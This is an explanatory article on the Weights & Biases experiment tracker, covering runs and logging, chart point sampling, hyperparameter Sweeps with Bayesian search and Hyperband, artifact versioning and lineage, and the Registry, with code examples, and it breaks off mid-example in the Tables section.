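# The Weights and Biases experiment tracker: runs, Sweeps, Artifacts and Reports

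## What a run records and what its charts show

A program trains a machine-learning model by showing it examples, measuring its error and adjusting its weights, the model's internal numbers, to reduce that error. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. Before training, researchers choose other settings, called hyperparameters, such as how large each adjustment is (the learning rate), how many examples the program handles at once and how many passes it makes through the data. Nobody can calculate good values for these in advance, so people train the same model dozens of times with slightly different settings, and later they need to know which settings gave which result. They can record this in a spreadsheet, but everyone has to remember to fill it in.

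Weights & Biases is an experiment tracker, a tool that automatically records training as it happens. It consists of a Python package, wandb, which users add to their training script, and a server that stores what the script sends and plots it on web pages. The package is open source under the MIT licence, and the server runs either in the company's cloud or on a customer's own machines, according to the company's public code repository, *wandb/wandb*. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, bought Weights & Biases in May 2025, according to insideHPC's *CoreWeave Completes Acquisition of Weights & Biases* (2025).

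The run is the tool's basic unit. Weights & Biases' *Overview* of runs defines it as "a single unit of computation", which usually means one execution of a program, such as training a model. Each run has a unique ID and a readable name, which the software generates (for example, earnest-sunset-1) if the user doesn't provide one. The run's config holds its saved settings, mostly hyperparameters. Its metrics are named quantities that the program measures as it runs, such as validation loss, the error on examples kept out of training. Each row of logged metrics is a step. The run's history is the full series of rows, and its summary keeps a single value per metric. Runs belong to a project, a named collection under one user or team. The project's workspace is an interactive page that plots those runs together.

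### A training script, line by line

A minimal script needs four additions:

```python
import wandb

config = {"learning_rate": 0.01, "epochs": 10}
run = wandb.init(project="digit-reader", config=config)

for epoch in range(config["epochs"]):
    train_loss = train_one_epoch(model, config["learning_rate"])
    val_loss = evaluate(model)
    run.log({"train_loss": train_loss, "val_loss": val_loss})

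run.finish()
```

Calling `wandb.init` opens a run, creates the project if it doesn't exist yet, and saves the config. The config holds the values the script puts in it, which may differ from the ones used in training. If the code passes a learning rate of 0.001 to the training routine while the config dictionary still holds 0.01, the run will show 0.01. If the learning rate falls on a schedule, the run won't show the changes unless the script also logs the rate as a metric.

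Each call to `run.log` adds one step. Here a step equals an epoch, one full pass through the training data, only because the script calls `run.log` once per epoch. A script that logs every 100 weight updates will reach step 50 at about update 5,000, and one that makes separate calls for training loss and validation loss will use two steps per epoch. Weights & Biases' *class wandb.Run*, the reference page for the run object, advises users to think of the step as a timestamp. A script cannot go back and fill in an earlier step. To plot results by epoch or update, users usually log that number as its own metric and put it on the horizontal axis.

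By default, a run's summary keeps the last value of each metric, not the best. In the company's demonstration run, jolly-haze-4, the simulated loss falls to 0.034 at epoch 6 but ends at 0.105 at epoch 9, so a table of runs sorted by summary loss would rank it on a figure about three times its best. Calling `define_metric` before training can make the summary keep the minimum or maximum instead.

`run.finish` uploads any remaining data and closes the run. An exit code of zero marks the run as finished, and any other code marks it as failed. Many scripts instead put the run in a Python `with` block, which closes it automatically. Weights & Biases' *Experiments overview* notes that the block also marks the run as failed if the code raises an error.

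According to Weights & Biases, the package automatically samples the load on processors, memory, disk and network every 15 seconds and saves a copy of the program's terminal output. It also records the command that started the program, the Python version and the hardware, but not the training data. The documentation is inconsistent about whether code details are recorded by default. The *Overview* of logging lists the Git commit (the identifier of the exact version of the code), any uncommitted changes and the list of installed packages as things the user must switch on in the account settings. Elsewhere, Weights & Biases describes code logging as the default and explains how to switch it off. Users who need the commit can check a finished run to see whether it was recorded. The section on artifacts, the tool's versioned files, discusses how far such a record helps to reproduce a result.

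Logging does not make the training loop wait for the network. A call to `run.log` writes locally and returns, according to Weights & Biases' *Does logging block my training?*. A separate process on the same machine, wandb-core, handles run data, file uploads and system measurements, according to Weights & Biases' *wandb beta core*. The package holds new events in memory, writes them to a local .wandb file, and sends them to the server in the background. A short network failure therefore causes no data loss, but a sudden power cut could presumably lose the events still in memory. By default, every process that opens a run starts its own copy of wandb-core, which wastes memory on a machine with many workers. A beta command lets them share one copy.

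The package writes each run to a local file first, so it can record runs without a network connection. In offline mode it uploads nothing, and the command `wandb sync` sends the run to the server later. This is useful on research clusters whose compute nodes have no internet access, and Mila, the Quebec AI institute, includes the offline setting in its example job script for that reason. Until someone syncs the run, though, the only copy is on the cluster's disk, and colleagues have no web page where they can view it. The effect of running `wandb sync` without a path depends on the version. In version 0.28.0, it only lists the unsynced runs, according to Weights & Biases' *wandb sync*. According to the newer *wandb sync* page, it prompts for confirmation and then uploads them.

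### Where a run begins and ends

People often use "run" and "experiment" interchangeably, as does much of the company's documentation, but it helps to distinguish them. An experiment tries to answer a question and may take many runs. For example, testing two learning rates with five random seeds each takes ten runs. In MLflow, an open-source rival, an experiment is the container that holds runs, according to Databricks's documentation, so it roughly corresponds to a Weights and Biases project.

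A run is also distinct from a process, the operating system's instance of a running program. One process can open several runs in a row, and each run stays on the server after the process ends. Confusing a run with a checkpoint probably wastes the most time. A checkpoint is a saved file of the model's weights, usually with whatever else the program needs to resume training. The run's history holds numbers about the model, such as its loss over time, which aren't enough to resume training.

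While a run is active, the package sends regular signals to the server. When the signals stop, the server marks the run as crashed, which takes about five minutes if the operating system killed the job outright. To continue under the same ID, the restarted script passes that ID to `wandb.init` with a `resume` setting. Weights & Biases' *Resume a run* lists four values for this setting: "must" raises an error if the run doesn't exist, "allow" creates the run if it doesn't exist, "never" prevents reuse of an ID, and "auto" tries to find the interrupted run from the local directory. The company recommends "allow" with an explicit ID because "auto" can work incorrectly when several runs have failed in one directory.

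When a crashed run is resumed, logging continues from the last logged step, but the model restarts from its last checkpoint, which is usually earlier. Suppose a script logs every update, saves a checkpoint at update 9,000 and crashes at 9,400. The restarted job repeats 400 updates. The new values cannot replace the old ones, so they are added after them, and from then on the step number is 400 higher than the update number. Users have complained about this in *Overwrite previously logged metrics when resuming a run*, a thread on the company's forum. One person, whose evaluation code had failed partway through, wanted to fill in only the missing values, while others wanted to overwrite the old ones.

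Training spread over many machines strains the definition in another way, because one training now consists of many processes. Weights & Biases' *Log distributed training experiments* offers three arrangements:

- Only the coordinating process, known as rank 0, opens a run. This is common and simple, but the run then contains only the losses which that process can see.
- Every process opens its own run, and a shared group name ties them together in the workspace. Training on 64 processes gives 64 runs.
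- Every process writes to a single run in "shared" mode, with a label to show which machine each console line and system measurement came from.

The same training job can count as one run or as 64, depending on whether its 64 processes share a run or each log to their own. When processes share a run object, Weights and Biases does not guarantee the order in which their entries arrive, and leaves synchronisation to whoever writes the script.

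After forking or rewinding, a run no longer corresponds to a single execution. If a run has logged 300 steps and the researcher wants to try something different from step 200, either operation is possible. Weights & Biases' *Fork a run* describes the safer option, which creates a new run with its own ID from step 200 and leaves the original unchanged. Rewinding keeps the same ID. According to Weights & Biases' *Rewind a run*, the server cuts the history at step 200, accepts new values from there, recomputes the summary, and archives the old version with a link from the run's overview page. Console output and system measurements do not rewind with the metrics. Rewinding is still in private preview and has known performance problems, so the company generally encourages users to fork instead. Neither operation changes the model, so the script has to load the checkpoint from the right step itself.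 If it loads the wrong one, the curves will still join at step 200.

A run can be defined as whatever has been logged under one run ID, usually by one execution of one program. After a rewind, the same ID can lead to different curves than before. The web interface offers a separate "immutable" run ID for citing forked or rewound runs.

### How much a project can hold

Weights & Biases' *Logging at scale and performance* gives figures for the company's shared cloud service:

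| What to count | Suggested ceiling |
|---|---|
| Runs per project | 10,000 |
| Steps per run | 500,000 |
| Distinct metric names per project | 100,000 |
| Calls to `run.log` per minute | 1,000 |
| Logged values per minute | 100,000 |

These are guidelines, and the server still accepts data beyond them, but pages get slower. A run that logs at the full 1,000 calls a minute reaches 500,000 steps in a little over eight hours, while one that logs once a second takes almost six days. The slower rate is closer to the company's advice, on its reference page for the run object, not to call `run.log` more than a few times per second.

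The only hard limits are rate limits, which apply per project to both the number and the total size of requests over a moving time window. Paid plans have higher limits. When a script exceeds a limit, the server rejects the request and the package retries at growing intervals. Training continues, but `run.finish` may hang until the window resets, which keeps the script from exiting after training is done.

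The company blames slow projects more often on too many metric names than on too many steps. A line plot draws a limited number of points however long the run is, but a workspace in its default automatic mode creates a panel for every name. Names can also multiply unintentionally. The package flattens nested dictionaries, so one entry that holds statistics for each layer of a network can turn into hundreds of metrics. Scripts that put something unique in the name, such as the date, make the problem worse. If each run logs 1,000 names that no other run shares, 100 runs are enough to reach the limit, and the workspace fills with plots that have only one or two lines each. Switching the workspace to manual mode and adding only the panels that people need helps with the display, but the server still keeps the metrics that nobody plots.

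### A chart is not the record

If the loss in a 500,000-step run jumps at a single step and then returns to normal, the run's history contains the jump. The chart may not show it, depending on how its points are selected, because no screen has room for all 500,000.

According to Weights & Biases' *Sampling and Bucketing*, the server's earlier default was to return 1,500 randomly chosen points for any line longer than that. In a line of 500,000 points, a particular step had a 0.3% chance of being included. The server also sampled each metric separately, so if the loss and another metric jumped at the same step, the jump could easily appear on one chart and not the other.

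Random sampling is now an option, and the default is a mode the company calls full fidelity. According to Weights & Biases' *Point aggregation*, the software divides the horizontal axis into buckets, finds the minimum, maximum and last value in each, and draws the line through the last values. The number of buckets varies with the size of the chart and the number of runs on it. If there are 1,000, each covers 500 steps, and the line has a 0.2% chance of passing through a single-step jump, because the jump must fall on the last step of its bucket. The new default line is therefore slightly less likely to show such a jump than the random sample was.

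It does much better on longer disturbances. The table gives the chance that the line includes at least one affected step, still assuming 1,000 buckets:

| Length of the disturbance | 1,500 random points | Last value of 1,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 200 steps | 45% | 40% |
| 500 steps | 78% | 100% |

The company lists preserving spikes as an advantage of full fidelity. That is true of the minimum and maximum it computes for every bucket, but the chart shows those values as a shaded band around the line, and the shading is off by default. With minimum/maximum shading on, the jump would show every time. The setting is among the options for grouping runs, where someone looking at a single run may never find it.

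Zooming in far enough also reveals the jump, because the software recalculates the buckets for the visible steps. In a window of 50,000 steps, each bucket covers 50, and the chance of seeing the jump rises to 2%. At 1,000 steps or fewer, every point appears. But the run contains 500 windows of that size, so zooming is of little use to someone who doesn't already know where to look. Downloading the history is more dependable, because the method `scan_history` returns every logged value of a metric. One more line of Python finds the largest value and its step.

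A chart can only show steps that the script logged. If the script logs every hundredth update, the history misses 99 out of 100 jumps in the loss that last a single update, and no chart setting can recover them. To capture these jumps, the script can track the highest loss since it last logged and record that as a second metric.

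## Sweeps: searching for good hyperparameters

A sweep automates the search for good hyperparameters, which by hand means editing the script, starting a run, waiting for the result and editing again. Each trial in a sweep is a run. The user writes a configuration that lists the hyperparameters and the values each may take. A controller, which normally runs on the company's servers, picks the settings for each trial. Agents, which are processes on the user's machines, fetch those settings and start the training script.

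The configuration below searches for a learning rate, a batch size (how many examples the program handles at once) and a dropout rate (the share of the network's units that training switches off at random, so that the model doesn't just memorise its examples):

```yaml
program: train.py
method: random
run_cap: 36
metric:
  name: val_loss
  goal: minimize
parameters:
  learning_rate:
    distribution: log_uniform_values
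    min: 0.0001
    max: 0.1
  batch_size:
    values: [32, 64, 128]
  dropout:
    values: [0.1, 0.3, 0.5]
early_terminate:
  type: hyperband
  max_iter: 27
  eta: 3
  s: 2
```

The script must log the target metric under exactly the name given here. The `run_cap` line ends the sweep after 36 runs, and the last block stops weak runs early. Weights & Biases' *Sweep configuration options* lists the other keys.

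The command `wandb sweep` registers the configuration and prints a sweep ID, which the user passes to each agent. According to Weights & Biases' *initialize sweeps*, the controller issues settings for another run whenever one completes. An agent polls the server, starts one run for each set of values it receives, and exits when the sweep ends or it reaches its own run limit, according to Weights & Biases' *wandb agent*.

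The script also has to use the settings it receives. The minimal script in the previous section would not, because it reads the learning rate from its own dictionary. In a sweep, `run.config` would show a different learning rate for every run, but every run would train at 0.01. Replacing `config["learning_rate"]` with `run.config["learning_rate"]` fixes this.

### The user supplies the machines

A sweep supplies settings, not computing power. Nothing trains until someone starts an agent on a machine with free capacity. On a shared cluster, that means asking the scheduler for it. The Kempner Institute's *Weights & Biases*, a handbook page for researchers at Harvard, does this with two lines in a job script for Slurm, the program that queues jobs on the cluster:

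```bash
#SBATCH --array=1-12%2
wandb agent --count 1 your_entity/your_project/your_sweep_id
```

Slurm launches up to 12 jobs, two at a time. Each job starts an agent, which does one run and exits. The 36-run sweep above would therefore need an array of 36 jobs. Without `--count 1`, each agent keeps fetching settings until the sweep ends or Slurm stops the job. The Kempner Institute notes that reusing agents this way makes better use of the processors but makes it harder to match a run to its job. With one run per job, a researcher who finds a failed run can go straight to that job's log.

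Limiting each job to one run disables a safeguard. In *Early Terminate Failing with Exit Code 1*, a thread on the company's forum, a Weights and Biases employee said that by default an agent shuts down after three failures in its first 60 seconds, or if its first five runs all fail. An agent limited to one run can't reach either number, so a typo in the script will make all 12 jobs fail, one after another. The script is worth testing with a single job first.

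On a machine with several graphics processors (GPUs), the user starts one agent per GPU and assigns each agent its GPU through an environment variable, as Weights & Biases' *parallelize agents* describes. Agents need to reach the server, so a sweep won't work on compute nodes without internet access unless the organisation hosts the server inside its own network.

### Grid, random and Bayesian search

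Grid search tries every combination of the listed values. With 4 learning rates, 3 batch sizes and 3 dropout rates, that makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 runs. A fourth hyperparameter with 3 values raises the total to 108. Grid results are easy to read, but grids waste runs when some hyperparameters matter much more than others. If only the learning rate affects the result, the 36 runs test just 4 learning rates, nine times each.

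Random search draws each value independently from a distribution, so 36 runs can test 36 different learning rates. The choice of distribution matters a lot here. Learning rates act by ratio: moving from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles every adjustment to the weights, while moving from 0.091 to 0.092 changes it by about 1%. People therefore usually draw the learning rate on a log scale, which gives each tenfold range the same chance:

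| Learning rate | Drawn uniformly | Drawn on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.9% | 33% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 9% | 33% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 90% | 33% |

A uniform draw would put fewer than one of the 36 runs, on average, in the lowest range. Sweeps draws uniformly by default, and one of Weights & Biases' own sample configurations sets only a minimum of 0.0001 and a maximum of 0.1 for the learning rate. Drawing on a log scale fixes this, but two options have similar names. `log_uniform_values` takes the limits as ordinary numbers, while `log_uniform` takes their natural logarithms. Someone who gives `log_uniform` the limits 0.0001 and 0.1 will get learning rates between about 1.0 and 1.1, which are far too high for most networks. A dropout rate with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1 will only ever be 0 or 1, because Sweeps draws only integers by default when both limits are written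 as integers.

Unlike grid and random search, Bayesian search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next settings. It fits a surrogate model, a statistical approximation that is quick to compute, to the settings and losses seen so far. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. A formula called the kernel determines how quickly this similarity fades as settings move further apart. For any untested settings x, the Gaussian process gives a predicted loss μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near settings already tried and grows with distance from them.

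The search then needs a rule for choosing where to look. The most popular one is expected improvement, which Farina (2024), in *Bayesian optimization*, defines as

EI(x) = E[max(0, f* − f(x))]

where f* is the lowest loss so far and f(x) is the unknown loss at x. Results worse than f* count as zero. For a Gaussian process the average works out to

EI(x) = (f* − μ) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (f* − μ) / σ

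where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal curve. Suppose the best loss so far is 0.30. One candidate has a predicted loss of 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and another has a predicted loss of 0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected improvements are 0.0108 and 0.0115, so the search picks the candidate with the worse prediction, because the model knows less about it and it could turn out much better.

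In the Weights and Biases forum thread *At which epochs does the hyperband algorithm of wandb checks for improvement?*, orphic-vis asked what the Sweeps engine uses. A staff member linked to the code and answered that it uses Gaussian process regression from scikit-learn, a common Python library, with a Matérn kernel and expected improvement as the rule for choosing which hyperparameters to try next. Users cannot change any of these.

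According to the reply to gurugecl, the Bayesian method scores a finished run by its best value of the target metric. This may differ from the figure in the run's summary, which is the last value by default. For a run that failed or crashed, the method uses the worst value the run logged. That makes sense if the settings caused the crash, for instance by making the loss explode. But if the machine just lost power, good settings get a bad score, and the surrogate is fitted to that score. Users can override the rule.

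Running many agents at once also weakens Bayesian search. If 12 agents start together, the controller has to propose 12 sets of values before it has any results. A new sweep doesn't use results from past sweeps by default, according to a staff member's reply in *Does a bayes search use info from past sweeps?*, but users can add earlier runs when they set one up in the web interface. They will often want to, since they can't edit a sweep's configuration once it has started.

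### Stopping weak runs early

Many bad settings give poor results long before training ends. Early termination compares runs partway through and stops the weak ones, which frees their agents for new trials. The only available algorithm is one the documentation calls Hyperband. With `max_iter` at 27, `eta` at 3 and `s` at 2, the software divides 27 by 3 twice, which gives 9 and 3, and checks each run after it has logged the target metric 3 times and again after 9.

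Suppose 27 runs each log the metric once per epoch, train for up to 27 epochs, and a third of them survive each check:

| Stage | Runs still training | Further epochs each | Epochs in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the check at 3 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| From 3 to 9 | 9 | 6 | 54 |
| From 9 to 27 | 3 | 18 | 54 |

The total is 189 epochs, compared with 729 if every run trained to the end. The risk is stopping a run that starts slowly but would have finished best. A low learning rate, for example, often looks poor after 3 epochs and good after 27.

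The name comes from *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016), but the tool works differently. The paper's algorithm trains a batch of settings to the same point, ranks them and keeps the best third. Weights and Biases compares each run separately with the values that other runs have reported so far. The staff member who answered orphic-vis explained that, to continue, a run has to be in the top 1/eta of the runs that reached the same check before it. The outcome therefore depends on the order of the runs. If each run were better than the last, the controller would stop none of them, and the sweep would run for the full 729 epochs. A "strict" mode prunes more runs and follows the paper more closely, but it is off by default.

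Nobody knows in advance whether 3 epochs are enough to judge a model, so Li and colleagues also had their algorithm try several schedules. With a maximum of 81 epochs, it runs five rounds, which they call "brackets". The first gives 81 settings one epoch each before making any cuts, and the last trains 5 settings for the full 81 epochs. The company's documentation uses "bracket" to mean a single check, and a sweep has only one schedule, which the user picks. The paper found Hyperband over 20 times faster than random search on three sets of images, but that result is for the full algorithm and shouldn't be applied to Sweeps. On two of the three sets, repeating only the most aggressive round did better than every other method tested, so a single schedule can work very well when it suits the problem.

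Noisy metrics made the Hyperband stopping rule in Sweeps too lenient. A 2020 bug report, preserved in Lightrun's *Hyperband stopping criterion too permissive with noisy metrics*, pointed out that the software compared a run's best value so far with single values from other runs, so one lucky measurement could keep a poor run going. A maintainer agreed in 2021 that this was wrong, and the company may have fixed it since.

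According to the documentation, the software looks for runs to stop only once every few minutes, which can leave little time to stop a short run. In *Early_terminate param for sweep configuration does not seem to work at all*, a staff member gave the user yanyiphei an example in which runs lasted about two minutes and the check came so late that only about 35 seconds remained to stop them. The software also didn't stop some longer runs of yanyiphei's. The user eventually concluded that the checks depend on how many times a run has logged the metric, not on the step number. The first check was set at 2,400, but no run had logged the metric that many times, so none reached it. The documentation now explains that the step number isn't used.

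### Complaints, and whether to use a sweep at all

Several users have complained that they can't tell what the Bayesian method is doing. In *More on Bayes method*, zyzhang accepted that the kernel was fixed but wanted to know which one, "so the whole thing is not just a blackbox to me". A staff member, who had already linked to a general article on Bayesian optimisation, promised to keep a note of the comments.

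Anyone can look up the kernel, however, because the company publishes the engine under the MIT licence. Weights & Biases' *sweeps 0.3.1* (2026) describes the package as containing the routines that generate suggestions in the company's backend. After reading the published code, yanyiphei traced a fault that stopped early termination from working, and the company then confirmed a bug and deployed a fix. But the investigation also found a counting error in the released package that was no longer in the newest code, so reading one version doesn't show for certain what the hosted controller runs.

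Being able to read the engine's code doesn't necessarily let users change how it searches. Users can run the controller themselves, but Weights & Biases' *local controller* recommends this only for debugging and developing algorithms, not for real searches. It is more practical to run the search in another program. Optuna, an open-source library for hyperparameter search, documents the kernel and selection rule of its Gaussian process method, and OptunaHub offers an add-on that records Optuna's trials in Weights & Biases.

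The company warns that Bayesian search "works well for small numbers of continuous parameters but scales poorly". Yet its own sample configuration for Bayesian search with early termination varies seven hyperparameters, all given as lists of discrete values, which makes 14,580 combinations. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard Bayesian methods did about as well as random search on problems with many dimensions. With seven or more hyperparameters and a few dozen runs, random search is probably the better choice, if only because it is simpler and any number of agents can work at once without making the search less effective.

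A sweep also optimises only one metric. Weights & Biases' *Optimizing multiple metrics* suggests combining several into a weighted sum, but the researcher must then decide before the search how much extra error to accept for, say, a smaller model. This mainly affects Bayesian search and early termination. Grid and random search don't use the metric to choose settings, so the script can log error and model size separately and the researcher can weigh them afterwards.

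Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, deliberately left a sweep command out of Trackio, its free experiment tracker. Hugging Face's *Hyperparameter Sweeps* argues that a sweep is a plain Python loop that starts one run per set of values and gives all the runs the same group name. With a loop, the user keeps full control and has nothing new to learn. The page provides short recipes for a grid search, a random search on a log scale and a Bayesian search with Optuna.

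This argument is strong for a single machine. Even on a cluster, grid and random search need little coordination, since each job can use its Slurm array index to pick its settings. The controller is more useful when the next decision depends on results from runs on other machines, as in Bayesian search and early termination. It also saves some bookkeeping when agents on several machines finish at different times. A team that uses neither Bayesian search nor early termination could drop Sweeps and lose mostly convenience.

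### The best run is partly lucky

Whatever the search method, people tend to sort the runs by score and take the top one. Two runs with identical settings rarely give the same result, because a random seed determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. If 20 runs differ only by seed and their scores follow a normal distribution, the best score is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. With 5 runs the figure is 1.2, and with 100 it is 2.5.

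If the model's average accuracy is 80% and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.5 percentage points, the best of the 20 runs will score about 80.9%. If those runs had also varied a hyperparameter that makes no difference, the sweep would appear to have found a value that improves accuracy by 0.9 points. In most sweeps the settings do matter, and the best run's lead over the average comes partly from better settings and partly from luck. If the true differences between settings are about as large as the noise between seeds, roughly half of the lead is luck.

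So a winning setting must be rerun with new seeds, leaving out the original score because luck inflated it. The runner-up must be rerun too, or the comparison will be unfair to whichever setting was rerun. A small grid sweep that varies only the seed can do this, provided the script reads the seed from the config. With five new runs for each setting and the same noise as before, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.3 points. A lead that is still 0.9 points after the reruns is probably real, while a lead of 0.3 could easily be chance.

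A hyperparameter setting can score best because it happens to suit the validation examples. Rerunning it with new seeds cannot remove this advantage, because every run is scored on the same examples. Measuring the advantage requires a separate test set that played no part in the search.

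## Artifacts, the Registry and Tables: tracing data and models

Rerunning a winning setting is a fair test only if the data is the same, but a run doesn't record its training data by default. That data can be recorded as an artifact, which is a named, versioned set of files that a run uses or produces, such as a dataset or a trained model. Weights & Biases' *Artifacts overview* describes a typical case, in which a training run takes in a dataset artifact and produces a model artifact.

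Simpler ways of storing files make it harder to track versions of data. A file saved with a run belongs to that run alone and has no version number that later runs can use to retrieve it. A Git commit records a version of the code, but most repositories leave out the data because Git handles gigabytes of images poorly. A cloud folder has room for the data, but its path stays the same when someone replaces the files inside.

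### Making a version

This script logs a folder of images as a dataset:

```python
with wandb.init(project="digit-reader", job_type="prepare-data") as run:
    data = wandb.Artifact("digits", type="dataset")
    data.add_dir("images")
    run.log_artifact(data)
```

The package computes a checksum for each file, a short string that in practice changes if any byte of the file changes. The list of files and checksums is the artifact's manifest, and a checksum of all the contents is its digest. If the project has no artifact called "digits", this one becomes version v0, according to Weights & Biases' *Create an artifact version*. Otherwise the software compares the new digest with that of the latest version. If they match, it does nothing, so a script can log the same folder every night without creating new versions. If they differ, it creates the next version, such as v1.

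Nobody can change a manifest after logging it, according to Weights & Biases' *Class wandb.Artifact*. Aliases are movable labels. "latest" moves to v1 automatically, while an alias such as "production" stays on v0 until someone moves it. Weights & Biases support staff told a user on the forum that changing an alias, a description or the metadata doesn't create a new version. The text describing v0 can therefore change even though its files can't.

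A user can correct a few labels without having the whole dataset on disk. Calling `new_draft` on an existing version gives an editable copy of its file list, and logging the draft creates a new version. Several runs can build one version together, for instance when 64 processes each evaluate part of a test set. Each run adds its files, and a final run locks the version after the others have finished.

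### What a new version costs

According to Weights & Biases, a new version of an artifact takes up space only for the files that changed. Suppose version v0 of a dataset has 10,000 images of 100 kB each, or 1 GB in all, and v1 replaces 100 of them. Version v1 still lists 1 GB of images but adds only 10 MB of storage. Deleting v0 afterwards would free only the 100 old images, also 10 MB, because v1 still uses the other 9,900.

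The saving depends on how the images are packed, since many training pipelines bundle small files into archives to read them faster. If the 100 replaced images are scattered at random, the cost of the same edit varies a great deal:

| How the images are stored | Files that change | New storage |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 separate images | 100 | 10 MB |
| 100 archives of 100 images | about 64 | about 640 MB |
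| One archive | 1 | 1 GB |

The documentation implies, but doesn't state, that changing one byte of a 1 GB file makes the server store the whole file again, because the file is the smallest unit it compares. Weights & Biases' *Lightweight dataset and model versioning* says the tool will "only save the changes or new data", which is true of whole files but misleading about edits within them. Hugging Face splits the model and dataset files it hosts into chunks of about 64 kB and stores only the chunks it doesn't already have, so a one-byte change would usually add about one chunk.

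A run doesn't end until its artifacts have finished uploading. Weights & Biases' *W&B Artifacts Overview* warns of difficulties with artifacts of 100 GB or more and recommends using references when data that large is already in a cloud bucket. By default, W&B stores uploaded files in a private Google Cloud bucket in the United States, according to Weights & Biases' *Manage artifact storage and memory allocation*. This location may rule out uploading some medical or personal data.

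### Files that stay in the user's own storage

A reference artifact records the location, size and usually the checksum of each file, while the files stay in the user's bucket or on a shared disk. Scripts use it much like any other artifact. Calling `download` fetches the files from their original location.

Someone could overwrite or delete the files in the bucket. If the bucket has object versioning, a setting that keeps old copies of overwritten files, the artifact also records each file's version ID, and `download` can fetch the right copy. Without those copies, `download` raises an error, according to Weights & Biases. The old copies last only as long as the bucket's owner pays to store them.

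Ordinary disks generally have no such setting. In *Version tracking for artifacts added by reference (files on local system)*, Chaitanya described a 30 GB dataset on a local disk, split into 0.5 GB files. After the files changed, the website showed a new version, and Chaitanya asked whether the old one could be recovered, suspecting that it couldn't. Without the old files or a backup, the data is lost. The old manifest can still prove that the data changed, which helps when a result stops reproducing.

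Users can also switch off checksums to create references faster. The software then creates a new version only if the address changes, so someone could replace every image in the bucket and the artifact would still be v0. The `verify` method, which checks downloaded files against the manifest, skips references. The documentation gives two different default limits on files in a referenced folder, 10,000 in the guide and 10 million on the artifact class reference page, so it is safer to set `max_objects` explicitly for a large folder.

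### From a bad model back to its data

The training script has to declare which artifacts it uses and produces:

```python
with wandb.init(project="digit-reader", config=config) as run:
    data = run.use_artifact("digits:v3")
    folder = data.download()
    train(folder)                       # writes model.pt
    model = wandb.Artifact("digit-model", type="model")
    model.add_file("model.pt")
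    run.log_artifact(model)
```

From these declarations the server builds a lineage graph, in which arrows lead from each dataset version to the runs that used it and from each run to what it produced. Suppose version v7 of the digit model keeps reading 1 as 7, and v6 didn't. A few lines of Python find the run behind v7 and that run's inputs:

```python
api = wandb.Api()
model = api.artifact("my-team/digit-reader/digit-model:v7")
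run = model.logged_by()
for artifact in run.used_artifacts():
    print(artifact.name)
```

If this prints digits:v3 and the same search for v6 prints digits:v2, the researcher can compare the two manifests and look at the images that changed. Perhaps 100 new images have the wrong labels. Calling `used_by` on digits:v3 then lists every other run that trained on them, which may be the more valuable result. If the learning rate also changed between v6 and v7, though, the researcher will need another run to tell which change caused the problem.

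Weights & Biases' *Explore artifact lineage graphs* explains that the graph depends entirely on what the script declares. A script that reads images straight from a folder leaves no dataset in the graph. A script can also declare an artifact without downloading it, so it could declare digits:v3 and train on something else. This can happen by accident because `download` doesn't remove files already in the destination folder. If a script downloads v3 into a folder that still holds v2, any images that are in v2 but not v3 will stay there. The model may then train on a mixture while the graph shows v3.

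NVIDIA, the chipmaker, uses artifacts throughout the training pipeline for Nemotron, its family of language models. The pipeline has three stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, supervised fine-tuning trains it on example instructions and answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good outputs. NVIDIA's *Artifact Lineage & W&B Integration* lists six artifact types, two for each stage:

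| Stage | Data artifact | Model artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | `DataBlendsArtifact-pretrain`: text converted to tokens | `ModelArtifact-pretrain`: the base model |
| Supervised fine-tuning | `DataBlendsArtifact-sft`: packed example conversations | `ModelArtifact-sft`: the instruction-tuned model |
| Reinforcement learning | `DataBlendsArtifact-rl`: prompts | `ModelArtifact-rl`: the final model |

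An engineer can follow the graph from the final model to the prompts and the instruction-tuned model, then to the base model and its pretraining data. The raw text isn't one of the six types, so tracing a fault in the text may require searching outside the graph. NVIDIA's sample code for custom artifacts uploads small files but only references the checkpoint directory on shared storage. This is sensible for very large models but leaves their checkpoints exposed to the overwriting problem. According to the documentation, the artifact system "currently requires W&B", and a version that works with other trackers was in development.

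### The Registry

The Registry is a catalogue of chosen versions. A team may log hundreds of versions of a model, and the catalogue lets colleagues elsewhere in the organisation find the one to use. An organisation starts with one registry for models and one for datasets, and each contains collections, one per task. To share digit-model:v7, someone links it to a collection. According to Weights & Biases' *Registry overview*, the link is a pointer, so it doesn't duplicate the files. Unlinking removes the version from the collection but doesn't delete the original.

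Collections number their versions separately, so digit-model:v7 becomes v0 if it is the first version linked to its collection. Anyone who writes "v0" in a message should give the full name. Weights & Biases warns that linking also cancels any expiry date on the artifact, and that unlinking doesn't restore it. If a team set a dataset of patient records to expire after 30 days and then linked it for a colleague, the team would keep those records indefinitely unless someone set the date again.

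Each registry has its own administrators, members and viewers, so an organisation can let many people use a model but let only a few change which version they get. A deployment script can load whichever version has the alias "production", and moving that alias to another version switches the model the next time the script loads it. Artifacts logged under a personal account can't be linked to a registry, so a researcher who logged a model there has to log it again under the team's account.

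The Registry replaces the older Model Registry, which held only models and showed them only to members of one team. Weights & Biases' *0.70.x* (2025) declared the new Registry generally available in July 2025 and said that organisations would move over in stages. The company's migration guide classes the old registry as end-of-life. The company copies its contents into the new Registry, makes the old one read-only and later hides it. Existing code mostly still works because the software redirects the old paths, but only for collections that existed before the move. According to Weights & Biases, a script that uses an old path to link a model to a new collection will fail.

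### Tables: one row per prediction

Two models can both get 95% of 10,000 test images right and still make very different mistakes. Their 500 errors each might be the same images or have none in common, and the accuracy figure can't tell these cases apart. A Table can, because it records each prediction in its own row:

```python
columns = ["id", "image", "prediction", "truth"]
table = wandb.Table(columns=columns)
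for image_id, image, truth in test_images:
    guess = model.predict(image)
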